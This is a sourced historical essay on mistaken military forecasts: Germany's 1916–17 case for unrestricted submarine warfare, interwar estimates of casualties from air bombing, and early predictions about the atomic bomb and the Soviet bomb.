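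Hurd also claims, on weaker evidence than he has about Germany, that hardly any naval officer of any country had seriously considered sinking merchant ships in this way. Fisher, the best-known admiral in Britain, plainly had. As an official historian, Hurd also had some reason to present the danger as one nobody could have foreseen.

Hurd dates the change to the autumn of 1914. By then the Royal Navy had driven German shipping from the outer seas, and U9 had shown how easily a submarine could sink a warship with a trained crew. Unarmed steamers would be even easier to sink. On 4 February 1915, six months into the war, the German Admiralty declared the waters around Britain and Ireland, including the whole English Channel, a war zone. The proclamation, reprinted in *New York Times Current History* (1915), warned that attacks meant for enemy ships might also endanger neutral ones.

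For the next two years Germany broke the rule, gave assurances, and broke it again. Its submarines killed hundreds of Americans, and American protests after sinkings such as that of the liner *Lusitania* often made Germany back down. Gay describes the growing pressure on Germany to abandon the rule. The British blockade was cutting off food, fuel and war materials. The Germans believed that Britain had broken the law first by stopping neutral trade with Germany, and they saw no reason to be the only ones bound by it. British defences added to the pressure, because Q-ships and armed merchant ships made it more dangerous for a U-boat to surface and obey the rule.

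In practice, restraint depended on what a country stood to lose by it, rather than on the country's civilised character, as Churchill had assumed. In 1915 the Germans feared American entry into the war more than they wanted the extra sinkings, but by January 1917 they had reversed that judgment. Anyone who relies on a legal limit in a long war, on submarines then or on military AI now, has to consider what the losing side would give up by obeying it.

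### Holtzendorff's arithmetic

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German Admiralty Staff, made the case for dropping the rule completely. In a memorandum sent on 22 December 1916 to the army's commander, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, Holtzendorff (1916) promised to defeat Britain by the following August. His target was *cargo space*, the total tonnage of the ships that supplied Britain.

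He estimated that Britain owned about 20 million tons of shipping. He set aside 8.6 million tons that the military had taken, 2 million that served Britain's allies, and smaller amounts for coastal trade and repairs. That left at most 8 million tons to supply the country, and port records for the summer of 1916 suggested even less. He then worked out how much five months of unrestricted attacks would remove.

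| Step in the calculation | Million tons |
|---|---|
| British ships supplying Britain | 6.75 |
| Ships of other countries at war with Germany | 0.9 |
| Neutral ships | 3.0 |
| Total, as Holtzendorff rounded it | 10.75 |
| Ships sunk in five months, at 600,000 tons a month | 3.0 |
| Neutral ships too frightened to sail (two fifths of 3 million) | 1.2 |
| Total lost to Britain | 4.2, or 39 per cent |

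He wrote that Britain could not bear such a loss and would have to ask for peace within five months. If submarines kept to the existing limits, they would sink about 400,000 tons a month, a loss of only 18 per cent, and scare nobody off. He also thought the timing was unusually good because harvests had failed across the world. Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. The campaign had to start by 1 February to finish before the next harvest.

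Bankers, merchants, farmers and industrialists helped to prepare the memorandum's case, according to the historian Holger Herwig, whose description of them is quoted in a note to the English translation. In *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Herwig writes of success guaranteed "by slide-rule calculations". Ten such experts had already answered questions from the navy in February 1916, and all agreed that Britain would have to seek peace within six months.

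Holtzendorff's sums are correct, but they don't support his conclusion. To show that a 39 per cent loss of shipping would force Britain to surrender, he needed to know how little shipping Britain could live on, which he never calculated. He thought a loss of 18 per cent would not be enough and one of 39 per cent would be, mostly because of his opinions about the British. He wrote that their government lacked the authority to ration food and that their people lacked the discipline to accept rationing.

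He also assumed that the British would keep using their ships in the same way as their losses grew. If the government had moved just one million of the 8.6 million tons in military use back to supplying the country, the loss would have fallen from 39 to about 30 per cent. More than a quarter of the expected loss also depended on frightening neutral crews, an effect no one could measure in advance.

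Holtzendorff's treatment of the United States depended on the same forecast. He accepted that the campaign would probably bring America into the war, but he thought this would hardly matter. The Americans could add few merchant ships at first, they could not bring over many troops without ships, and their money would not stop submarines. He also expected that they would not fight on alone once Britain had given up. If Britain was still fighting in September, however, Germany would have gained a powerful enemy for nothing. Holtzendorff promised "an absolute certainty of success", so he thought he didn't need a plan for that case, and the memorandum contains none.

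Some senior Germans opposed the plan. Karl Helfferich, the Vice-Chancellor, considered resigning over it, and the ambassador in Washington, Count Bernstorff, believed the Americans could fight effectively if they chose to. But the army had no better idea for winning, and on 8 January 1917 Hindenburg said, "The situation cannot get any worse." The Kaiser's government approved the plan the next day.

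### Why Britain held out

Gay writes that for several months in 1917 the U-boats sank ships at or above the rate Holtzendorff had promised. The editors of the English translation of Holtzendorff likewise report that the U-boats destroyed as much tonnage as he had thought would force Britain to make peace. The British were badly frightened, and Herwig quotes a warning that the Allies might collapse in 1918, so it would be wrong to call the campaign hopeless from the start. But Britain was still fighting in August 1917.

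The most important change came in 1917, when the government overrode the Royal Navy's objections and ordered merchant ships to sail in convoy, which Churchill had hoped to avoid. Sinkings then slowed.

A convoy is much harder to find than the same ships sailing separately, even though it looks like a bigger target. If forty steamers cross the same stretch of sea one by one, a submarine that can spot smoke ten miles away gets forty chances to meet a ship. If they sail together in a block a few miles wide, it gets one chance, or slightly more because the block is wider than a single ship. If the convoy passes out of range, the submarine may see nothing else for days. If the submarine finds the convoy, it can usually attack only a few ships before the escorts force it to dive, and by attacking it reveals roughly where it is. Scattering the ships, as Churchill had proposed in 1914, gives the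 submarine many separate targets, none of them escorted.

Convoys were not new in 1917. Churchill had organised them for troopships in the Indian Ocean in September 1914, when German cruisers were operating there. His orders also show why the navy disliked using convoys for ordinary trade. The troopships could leave only once a fortnight, when escorts were ready, and he told the army to plan around that schedule. Merchant ships waiting in port deliver no cargo, so when cargo space is already short, the delay looks much like a loss.

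The navy also lacked escorts. Destroyers were the best ships for hunting submarines, but Jellicoe wanted them to protect his battleships, and in November 1914 he told the Admiralty that losing twelve of them would seriously endanger the fleet. That autumn, Churchill and Fisher had ordered 65 large destroyers and 107 sloops and smaller anti-submarine vessels as part of a larger building programme. Churchill later said the whole programme was "a providential aid" when the real submarine campaign came more than two years afterwards.

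The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and its navy soon helped fight the U-boats. In his memorandum, Holtzendorff had considered American merchant ships, troops and money, but not American warships at sea. He was right that the American army would be slow to arrive, since it made little difference on the Western Front for another year. The British also accepted some hardship and, late in the war, rationing, though he had said they lacked the discipline for it.

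If Germany had waited, it might have faced weaker enemies without the Americans, because Russia fell into revolution within weeks of the decision and much of the French army mutinied that spring. Hindenburg could not have known this in January, but he could have asked what would happen if the navy was wrong by six months, and a fair answer would have made the gamble look much worse. Holtzendorff's good figures for sinkings probably made this question harder to raise, because his critics were arguing about British morale and American intentions and had no figures of their own.

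### The same rule in the next war

A US Navy paper from about 1923, reprinted in theleansubmariner's *Memorandum Number 68* (2017), reports that after the First World War public feeling throughout the world favoured banning submarines because of how Germany had used them. Governments kept their submarines but agreed, in treaties of 1930 and 1936, that submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships. The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 largely because Germany broke those rules, signed both treaties. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its forces to begin unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

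## Why was bombing from the air expected to end wars within weeks?

Between the world wars, many air force officers expected fleets of bombers to decide the next war within weeks, before armies could affect the outcome. Many politicians, journalists and doctors believed them. The officers based their forecast on tons of bombs, much as Admiral Holtzendorff had based his promise of peace in five months on tons of shipping.

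### Douhet's theory and his sums

The best-known version of the theory came from Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. Trench warfare had killed millions of soldiers without deciding the war quickly. Douhet wanted to fly over the trenches and bomb the enemy's main cities at the start of a war, causing so much death and disorder that the enemy would soon give in. Corum (1998), in *Inflated by Air*, explains that Douhet thought this more humane than trench warfare, because a short war might kill tens of thousands of people, mostly civilians, instead of millions. In Douhet's story about a future war, German bombers could defeat France in a couple of weeks.

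Douhet supported the theory with arithmetic. He assumed that a 100-kilogram bomb would destroy everything in a circle 50 metres across. A target 500 metres across has a hundred times the area, so it needs a hundred bombs, or ten tons. A bomber of the day could carry perhaps two tons, so five bombers could destroy the target, and Douhet doubled the number to ten to be safe. (Corum gives 50 metres as the radius of the circle, but Douhet's totals follow only if it is the diameter.)

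Even with the doubling, the calculation works only if at least half the bombs land inside the target and hardly any fall on ground that another bomb has already wrecked. It also gives only the area destroyed. Douhet had no calculation showing that a government would surrender once its cities were destroyed, just as Holtzendorff had none for how little shipping Britain could survive on.

Airmen in other countries held similar views, and not all of them got these from Douhet. Williamson Murray's *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* notes that Arthur Harris and John Slessor, two senior British air commanders of the Second World War, said they had not heard of him before the war. British doctrine owed much more to Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s. Trenchard told his staff in 1923 that in a bombing duel the French would probably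 "squeal before we did", and that extra bombers would do more for Britain than extra fighters. The airmen were all arguing from the same few raids of the First World War, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it.

### Where fifty casualties a ton came from

In 1922 Britain briefly feared war with France. The RAF's Air Staff estimated that if France doubled its air force to 2,000 aircraft and sent half of them against London, there would be 20,000 casualties in the first week. By 1924 the staff had settled on a rule that each ton of bombs dropped on a crowded city would cause 50 casualties, 17 dead and 33 wounded. At that rate, 400 tons would cause 20,000 casualties.

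Most of the bombing in the First World War had been much less deadly. By Corum's figures, German Zeppelin airships dropped 175 tons on England and killed about 500 people, roughly 3 per ton. British bombers dropped 543 tons on German cities in the last months of the war and killed 797, about 1.5 per ton. Even that rate may be too high, because Corum lists only 380 wounded in those raids, and bombs usually wound more people than they kill.

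The higher figure came from the German aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of British social policy in the Second World War, gives the Air Staff's figures. Raids on the whole country during the First World War caused 16 casualties per ton of bombs. Two daylight raids on London caused 121 per ton, mostly because of the raid on 13 June 1917, when twenty bombers killed 162 people and injured 432, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). Sixteen night raids on London caused 52 per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to fifty.

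Sixteen small raids were a poor sample, though it was sensible to use London's figures to plan for London. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss lists the faults in the Air Staff's estimate. The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter another 28. Without those 158, and with the later tonnage, the rate falls from 52 casualties per ton to 38. Only a quarter of the casualties had died, but the Air Staff assumed a third.

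A fixed casualty rate per ton was also unrealistic. After a few days of heavy bombing, many people would have left London or found better shelter, so each further ton would have hurt fewer people.

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number fifty had come from. They kept multiplying it by the Air Staff's rising estimates of how many bombs an enemy could drop. The last column of this table shows the results of the same multiplication.

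| Year of estimate | Tons of bombs a day | Casualties a day at fifty per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700, for two weeks | 35,000 |

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence considered a possible attack that would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Air Staff also allowed for a single opening attack with 3,500 tons of bombs.

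In late 1938 the Home Office's air-raid department raised the expected rate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, because 42 tons dropped on Barcelona that March, during the Spanish Civil War, had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, which came to only 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell whether anyone had passed these figures on to all the officials who needed them.

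### What the bombs did to British cities

Germany bombed British cities heavily during the Blitz, from September 1940 to May 1941. Titmuss, in *Arithmetic of Stress*, calculates that each ton of high explosive dropped on a large city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. That total of 15 to 20 casualties per ton matches the late report from Barcelona and is about a third of the Air Staff's figure.

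The tonnage forecast was even less accurate. The planners expected the Germans to drop close to 10,000 tons on London in the first fortnight, but German aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war. The planners multiplied tons by casualties per ton, so the errors in the two figures compounded. About 60,000 British civilians died in air attacks of all kinds, including the flying bombs and rockets of 1944 and 1945, a tenth of the sixty-day forecast.

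The forecasts may have caused part of the gap themselves by prompting precautions. Fear of bombing had led the government to build shelters and move mothers and children out of the cities, and Titmuss thinks these measures probably saved lives. He doesn't believe they can explain the whole gap, and also blames uncritical use of the old figures and a lack of research on the effects of high explosive.

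Forecasts of panic rested on even less evidence. In 1938 a group of eminent London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which, based on official casualty estimates, meant three to four million psychiatric cases in six months. The police asked for 17,000 regular soldiers to control crowds leaving London. Titmuss searched thousands of government papers and found hardly any basis for these fears beyond instinct. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the war there had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness. The expected mass panic did not occur in Britain either.

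Officials prepared for mass death and panic but gave little thought to people who would survive without a home. In 1939 the ministry sent out a million burial forms. They had overestimated the deaths from bombing and underestimated the damage to houses, so the number of homeless people took them by surprise. In the London raids of autumn 1940, each ton of bombs left about 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently. By June 1941, some 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily.

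### Hospital beds and the Munich crisis

In the autumn of 1941 Churchill, by then Prime Minister, complained in a letter to Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that the Air Staff had greatly misled the country before the war. As evidence, he said that the government had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (Biddle 2002) quotes the letter.

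The real numbers are less extreme than Churchill's. The Air Staff's estimates implied a need for between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds (Titmuss, *Preparations*). The Ministry of Health rejected this as impossible, and in April 1939 a Cabinet committee set a target of 300,000, the most it thought the country could manage. Two months into the war, the responsible minister told Parliament that 170,000 beds were vacant (Hansard, 1939). In September 1940, the worst month of continuous bombing, the number of raid casualties in hospital on any day peaked at 7,380 (Titmuss, *Hospitals in Demand*). The target was therefore about forty times that peak, compared with 125 times by Churchill's figures.

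The error harmed sick people. Titmuss, in *Hospitals in Transition*, reports that hospitals had cleared about 140,000 beds of patients at the outbreak of war, and many sick civilians in the cities then could not get treatment. The army used some of the beds, sending about 82,000 sick soldiers to them in the first eight months. Hospitals also gained new equipment and specialist centres that they had needed for years.

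Churchill's more serious charge concerned the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. He told Portal that the exaggerated picture of bombing had depressed the statesmen responsible and "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia". Churchill was not a neutral judge, having opposed the Munich agreement, but Murray's research supports him. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain used forecasts of a sudden German air attack to win his Cabinet over to appeasement. The Air Ministry concluded that month that the fear of such an attack was unwarranted, but the earlier estimates had already influenced opinion. Parisians were also frightened, and a third of them left the city during the crisis.

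It is hard to say how far the estimates changed British policy, because Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war. At the least, they made it harder to argue for resisting Germany. The RAF had promoted the bomber partly to deter Britain's enemies, but Biddle observes that in 1938 its claims deterred Britain. The RAF also misunderstood the German air force, whose main job was to support the army.

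### Radar and the Butt Report

The politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." This was a fair judgement at the time, because bombers were about as fast as the fighters that had to catch them, and defenders could not tell where the bombers would cross the coast. Fighters had to patrol in the hope of meeting them, which used up fuel and pilots for very few interceptions.

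Radar, which Britain developed from 1935, removed the attacker's advantage of surprise. A radar station sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their echo from an aircraft to find its distance and direction long before anyone can see it. Fighters could then wait on the ground until controllers knew where to send them. Hugh Dowding, who ran the RAF's research in the early 1930s and later its Fighter Command, built the system almost in spite of the Air Staff, which regarded defence as a waste of aircraft. Chamberlain's government helped him, as it preferred fighters, mostly because they cost less than bombers.

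In the summer of 1940 Dowding's fighters won the Battle of Britain. The Germans turned to bombing at night, when fighters still had great trouble finding the bombers. Most bombers in the Blitz did get through, so Baldwin was partly right, but darkness also made it harder for the crews to find and hit their targets.

The British faced the same choice over Germany and also switched to bombing mostly at night. For two years their commanders judged the results largely by what the crews told them. The Butt Report of 1941 checked those accounts against photographs and found that on any given night only about one crew in five had dropped its bombs within five miles of the target. A circle of that radius has roughly a thousand times the area of the target in Douhet's example.

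The RAF had received warnings that bombers might miss their targets. In 1917 a British naval airman, Lord Tiverton, reported that five squadrons could set out for one target and only one reach it, while the other four bombed four different villages and believed they had hit the target. In a trial in 1937, Bomber Command spent a week attacking thirty old aircraft parked in a circle 1,000 yards across. It wrecked 13 and missed 11 entirely, though nobody was shooting back. Murray blames the Air Staff for assuming that there was no serious problem to solve, but not for the poor results themselves, given what it had to work with.

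American airmen had a different theory, but it failed at a similar point. They planned to destroy a few vital parts of the enemy's economy by accurate daylight bombing, rather than to frighten civilians. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School calculated that losing 49 power stations in the north-eastern United States might push the country's economy to breaking point. They also taught that bombers flying in tight formation could defend themselves without fighter escorts. This was more plausible in the early 1930s, before radar, than in 1943, when Germany had it. By late that year, Biddle writes, German defences had all but grounded the Anglo-American offensive. It recovered in 1944, when the Americans had fighters with enough range to escort the bombers.

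### Why the airmen were so sure

Biddle's explanation starts with the RAF's position after 1918, when it was a new service with a shrinking budget and the army and navy wanted its aircraft back. The RAF had reason to claim that bombers could win a war alone, because the country might not need a separate air force if they could only help soldiers and sailors. American airmen, who belonged to the army and wanted independence, had the same reason to make large claims. Biddle thinks strong interests usually affect how people interpret the evidence, and she does not accuse the British or American airmen of lying.

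The expectation rested partly on exaggerated accounts of British bombing in the First World War. *Biplanes and Bombsights* (Williams, 1999) compares the Air Ministry's 1920 report on the bombing of Germany with seven volumes of notes from RAF intelligence officers who had inspected the damage. The bombing had achieved much less than the ministry reported, and the British had lost more aircraft and crews. Trenchard had commanded the main bombing force in 1918, and his headquarters had written the accounts of its success. He and his colleagues relied heavily on bombing's effect on morale, which they supposed was far greater than the physical damage, though nobody could measure it.

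Later tests did little to correct these expectations. The British and the Americans held exercises between the wars, but the rules favoured the bomber and assumed that people under attack would give way. Officers watched the air fighting in Spain and discounted whatever contradicted their expectations because they did not consider it a "first-class" war between major powers. European officers had dismissed colonial evidence about the machine gun in much the same way.

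News from Spain that did fit the theory was often wrong. The Basque government claimed that German aircraft had killed 1,654 people in Guernica in April 1937, and newspapers around the world printed the number. That would be about 41 deaths per ton of bombs. Corum thinks a total of 300 to 400 deaths is more likely, judging by the deadliest raids of the Second World War.

Institutional interest explains the RAF's claims better than it explains why others accepted them. The psychiatrists had no stake in the RAF, and neither did Lloyd's and the insurance companies, which refused in 1936 to cover property against war damage. Most outsiders could not check the numbers because the government had not paid for research on high-explosive bombs and kept most of its planning secret. Officials in the Ministry of Health's hospital division told one another that they doubted the Air Ministry's estimates,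 and asked whether a country with such casualties could go on fighting. But they did not feel qualified to challenge the airmen, and they did not share their doubts with other departments.

Titmuss judges the planners less harshly. He argues that their job was to prepare for the worst, and that they could not have known in 1938 that Germany would wait a year after the outbreak of war before attacking London. This is a good defence of preparing shelters and hospital beds, but a weaker one of the estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs, because people came to treat that worst-case guess as a forecast.

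### The ruined cities of 1943 to 1945

From 1943 the Allies had as many bombers as the theorists had imagined, and the results came much closer to the forecasts. In July 1943 the British dropped 4,644 tons of bombs on Hamburg and killed about 35,000 people, or 7.5 per ton. In February 1945 British and American bombers dropped 3,431 tons on Dresden and killed between 25,000 and 35,000. These raids killed 7 to 10 people per ton, about half the Air Staff's old figure of 17. Fire caused much of the loss of life. Churchill had warned in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack.

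Corum argues that the pre-war formulas overstated deaths by a factor of twenty, because Allied bombing killed only about one German for each ton of bombs aimed at a city. His average includes many bombs that missed and others that fell on districts people had already left. In the British cities that German bombs did hit, the formula was off by a factor of about four. The counts for Japan differ widely. American investigators estimated that conventional raids killed 210,000 people, or 1.3 per ton, while the Japanese government later put the number at 690,000, or 4.3 per ton. Corum trusts the American figure, partly because he thinks Japan had a motive to exaggerate, but that motive alone doesn't show that the Japanese count is wrong.

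Those investigators belonged to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official team that studied the effects of the bombing at the end of the war. They found that German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944, despite two years of increasingly heavy raids. It fell sharply only after the Allies had concentrated on bombing oil plants and railways. Morale suffered badly, and many Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, but most kept going to work. They lived in a police state, where discouraged civilians had no way to stop the war. Trenchard and Douhet had assumed, without explaining how, that frightened civilians would force their government to make peace.

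The Survey still judged Allied air power to have been decisive in western Europe. Rising output doesn't prove that the bombing failed, because Germany might have produced even more without it. The bombing also forced Germany to keep fighters and anti-aircraft guns at home that its armies needed at the front, as British planners had predicted in 1918. This diversion helped the Allied armies win a long war, but the theorists had expected bombing to make such a war unnecessary.

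Germany held out through years of bombing and surrendered only when Allied armies had overrun most of the country. Japan surrendered before any army landed on its main islands, but only after a long naval blockade, the burning of most of its large cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. Historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

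## What did the makers of the atomic bomb foresee, and what did they miss?

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 surprised nearly everyone except the people who had built them. A few physicists had been thinking about such a weapon for years, and had predicted in writing its radiation, the lack of any defence against it and the arms race that followed. They also made mistakes, as did the soldiers and politicians they advised, and some of the least accurate predictions were too pessimistic.

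### Szilard's chain reaction

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a British scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and was irritated. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes his recollection that, while crossing a street, he imagined an element whose atoms would each release two neutrons (particles from the atom's core) when split by one. Those two neutrons could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. In this *chain reaction* the number of atoms split doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings are enough to go from one atom to all the atoms in a pound of uranium.

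Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. The German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover until December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called *fission*. But Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells about a war with atomic bombs, and he quickly saw that a chain reaction might make such a bomb possible. He applied for a patent in 1934, and in 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

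Katja Grace, working for MIRI, a Californian institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, studied Szilard's efforts. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard was right that a chain reaction could work, and that a bomb using one would be thousands of times as powerful as existing bombs. He was also right that such weapons might matter in the conflict with Germany. Grace could not tell whether he meant his patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it failed to do either.

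This foresight was rare in 1933 but common six years later. Ord names only one other person who thought of the chain reaction before the discovery of fission, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

It still seemed doubtful that anyone could build a bomb, because early estimates called for tons of uranium, including a French physicist's figure of 44 tons in May 1939. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, instead did the calculation for nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. They estimated that a bomb would need about a pound, and in March 1940 they warned the British government.

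*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* predicted that one bomb would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and that the wind would carry radioactive material that might kill people several miles away. It argued that because no shelter could protect people on a large scale, "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with ..." Frisch and Peierls therefore wanted Britain to start work at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. This is the basic idea of nuclear deterrence, though they said they did not feel competent to discuss strategy.

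Frisch and Peierls also thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain because it would kill so many civilians. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that this moral problem was apparent before anyone had isolated a gram of uranium-235. But their concern wrongly predicted how governments would behave. By 1945 the British and Americans had already burned whole cities with ordinary bombs, and civilian deaths no longer ruled a weapon out.

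Frisch and Peierls also got some of the physics wrong. They expected anyone who entered the area in the days after the explosion to die. At Hiroshima the bomb exploded high in the air and left much less radiation on the ground than they had feared, and most people who went in to help survived. Their estimate of a pound of uranium was also far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, four fifths of it uranium-235. Ord says it would have worked with less than half as much, which is still many times a pound.

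Britain's MAUD committee, which followed up the memorandum, reported in July 1941 that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost about $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. These underestimates may have helped the project, because governments hesitate to spend heavily on a weapon that might never work, and a bomb that seemed to need only a few pounds of uranium looked much more worth the risk.

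### Warnings of an arms race

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worried more about what would happen after the war. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he met Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control, since the alternative was an arms race. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

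Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe write instead that Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression, when he had mostly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Roosevelt's later actions support this second account, since in September 1944 he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret and to have officials look into Bohr's activities.

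On 1 June 1945 the committee that advised the American government on the bomb recommended using it on Japan without warning. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, met under the physicist James Franck to consider the question, and gave the government their answer ten days later in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Its conclusions, reproduced in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, were that America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and that without effective international control an arms race was "certain to ensue" once the United States revealed what it had. The report's longest estimate, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), was that other countries might have nuclear bombs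 within ten years.

Bernard Brodie, an American scholar of naval strategy, worked out what the atomic bomb meant for armed forces in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). In the Second World War, a defence that shot down nine bombers in ten would have ended a bombing campaign, but if the tenth carried an atomic bomb, it could still destroy a city. Airmen in the 1930s had been wrong to think that nothing could stop the bomber, but atomic bombs made their claim nearly true. Having more bombs than the enemy would not help much once each side had enough to ruin the other. The only real protection was to make sure that any attacker would suffer the same in return. Until then the chief purpose of the military had been to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

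Brodie made his argument when only one country had the bomb, and that country had very few, so it described the late 1950s better than 1946.

### How long before a Soviet bomb?

The mutual threats Brodie described would begin once a second country had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. People with very different access to secrets had tried to predict when it would do so.

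| Who made the forecast | When | What they expected | Latest date this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior American science officials | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years | 1948 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Other countries might have bombs within ten years | 1955 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years | 1965 |
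| About 60 per cent of Americans in a poll | October 1947 | The Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity | 1947 |

Groves was the best-informed man on the list, but his estimate was the furthest off. He had directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and he knew how hard it had been. He thought Soviet industry was much too backward to repeat it, and in a 1948 magazine article he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. He also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium ore. In December 1945 he said they controlled 97 per cent of world output.

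Neither obstacle was as large as he thought. As Ord points out, lower-grade ore is common enough that nobody could corner the supply for long. A determined government could also afford the cost. Zaidi and Dafoe give an estimate that Soviet economic output in 1946 alone, even after the damage of the war, was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

The Soviet Union had excellent spies, and Groves could fairly have said that he didn't know how much they had stolen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. But Ord reports that historians usually credit the spying with saving one or two years. Uranium that Soviet troops seized in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about another year. Without this help, the Soviet bomb might have come in 1952, still thirteen years before the date Groves had predicted.

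Groves's estimate lasted so long partly because secrecy kept others from challenging it. He won disputes by pointing out that his critics lacked the secret information, and the project's rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from making the opposite case. He told few people about the uranium purchases, so even officials who relied on his forecast could not examine his reasons. President Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last came directly from Groves. The Air Staff's casualty estimates had gone unchallenged in much the same way in the 1930s.

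Groves could also misjudge which secrets mattered. He supported the publication of an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Zaidi and Dafoe call the report especially helpful to the Soviet project, while Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what spies had already sent. Both accounts say that the first edition mentioned an unexpected problem that had shut down American reactors, and that Groves cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the cut and learned that the problem was important.

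### War plans for bombs that did not exist

American planners at first treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the bombs they already had. This view was more reasonable in 1945 than it sounds now. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 70,000 people at once and 140,000 within five months, while the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed about 100,000 in a day. According to Ord, an atomic bomb probably still cost more to make than ordinary explosives of the same power. To an air force officer, its obvious advantage was that one aircraft could do as much damage as hundreds.

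Each service saw the bomb as a weapon for the war it already expected to fight. The army thought the bomb would help slow a Soviet advance but change little else. The air force came to believe it could win a war with a single heavy blow, as Douhet had promised in 1921.

In January 1946 a planning committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that it would need 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The airfields in the plan had no pits for loading atomic bombs into aircraft and nowhere to store the bombs. Because of Groves's secrecy, the officers who wrote war plans could not find out how many bombs existed. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the number in 1947.

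The planners therefore overestimated what they could do at the time. Few people foresaw how fast the number of nuclear weapons would then grow. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

### The Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946, the American government tried to prevent the arms race that Bohr and the Franck committee had predicted. In March, a State Department committee published a plan written mainly by Oppenheimer. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would spread the plants over several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

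Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the delegates (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch had changed the plan. He wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no right of veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, while America kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the state of its research and the size of its uranium supply, and that Baruch was asking to see both before America decided whether to continue the game.

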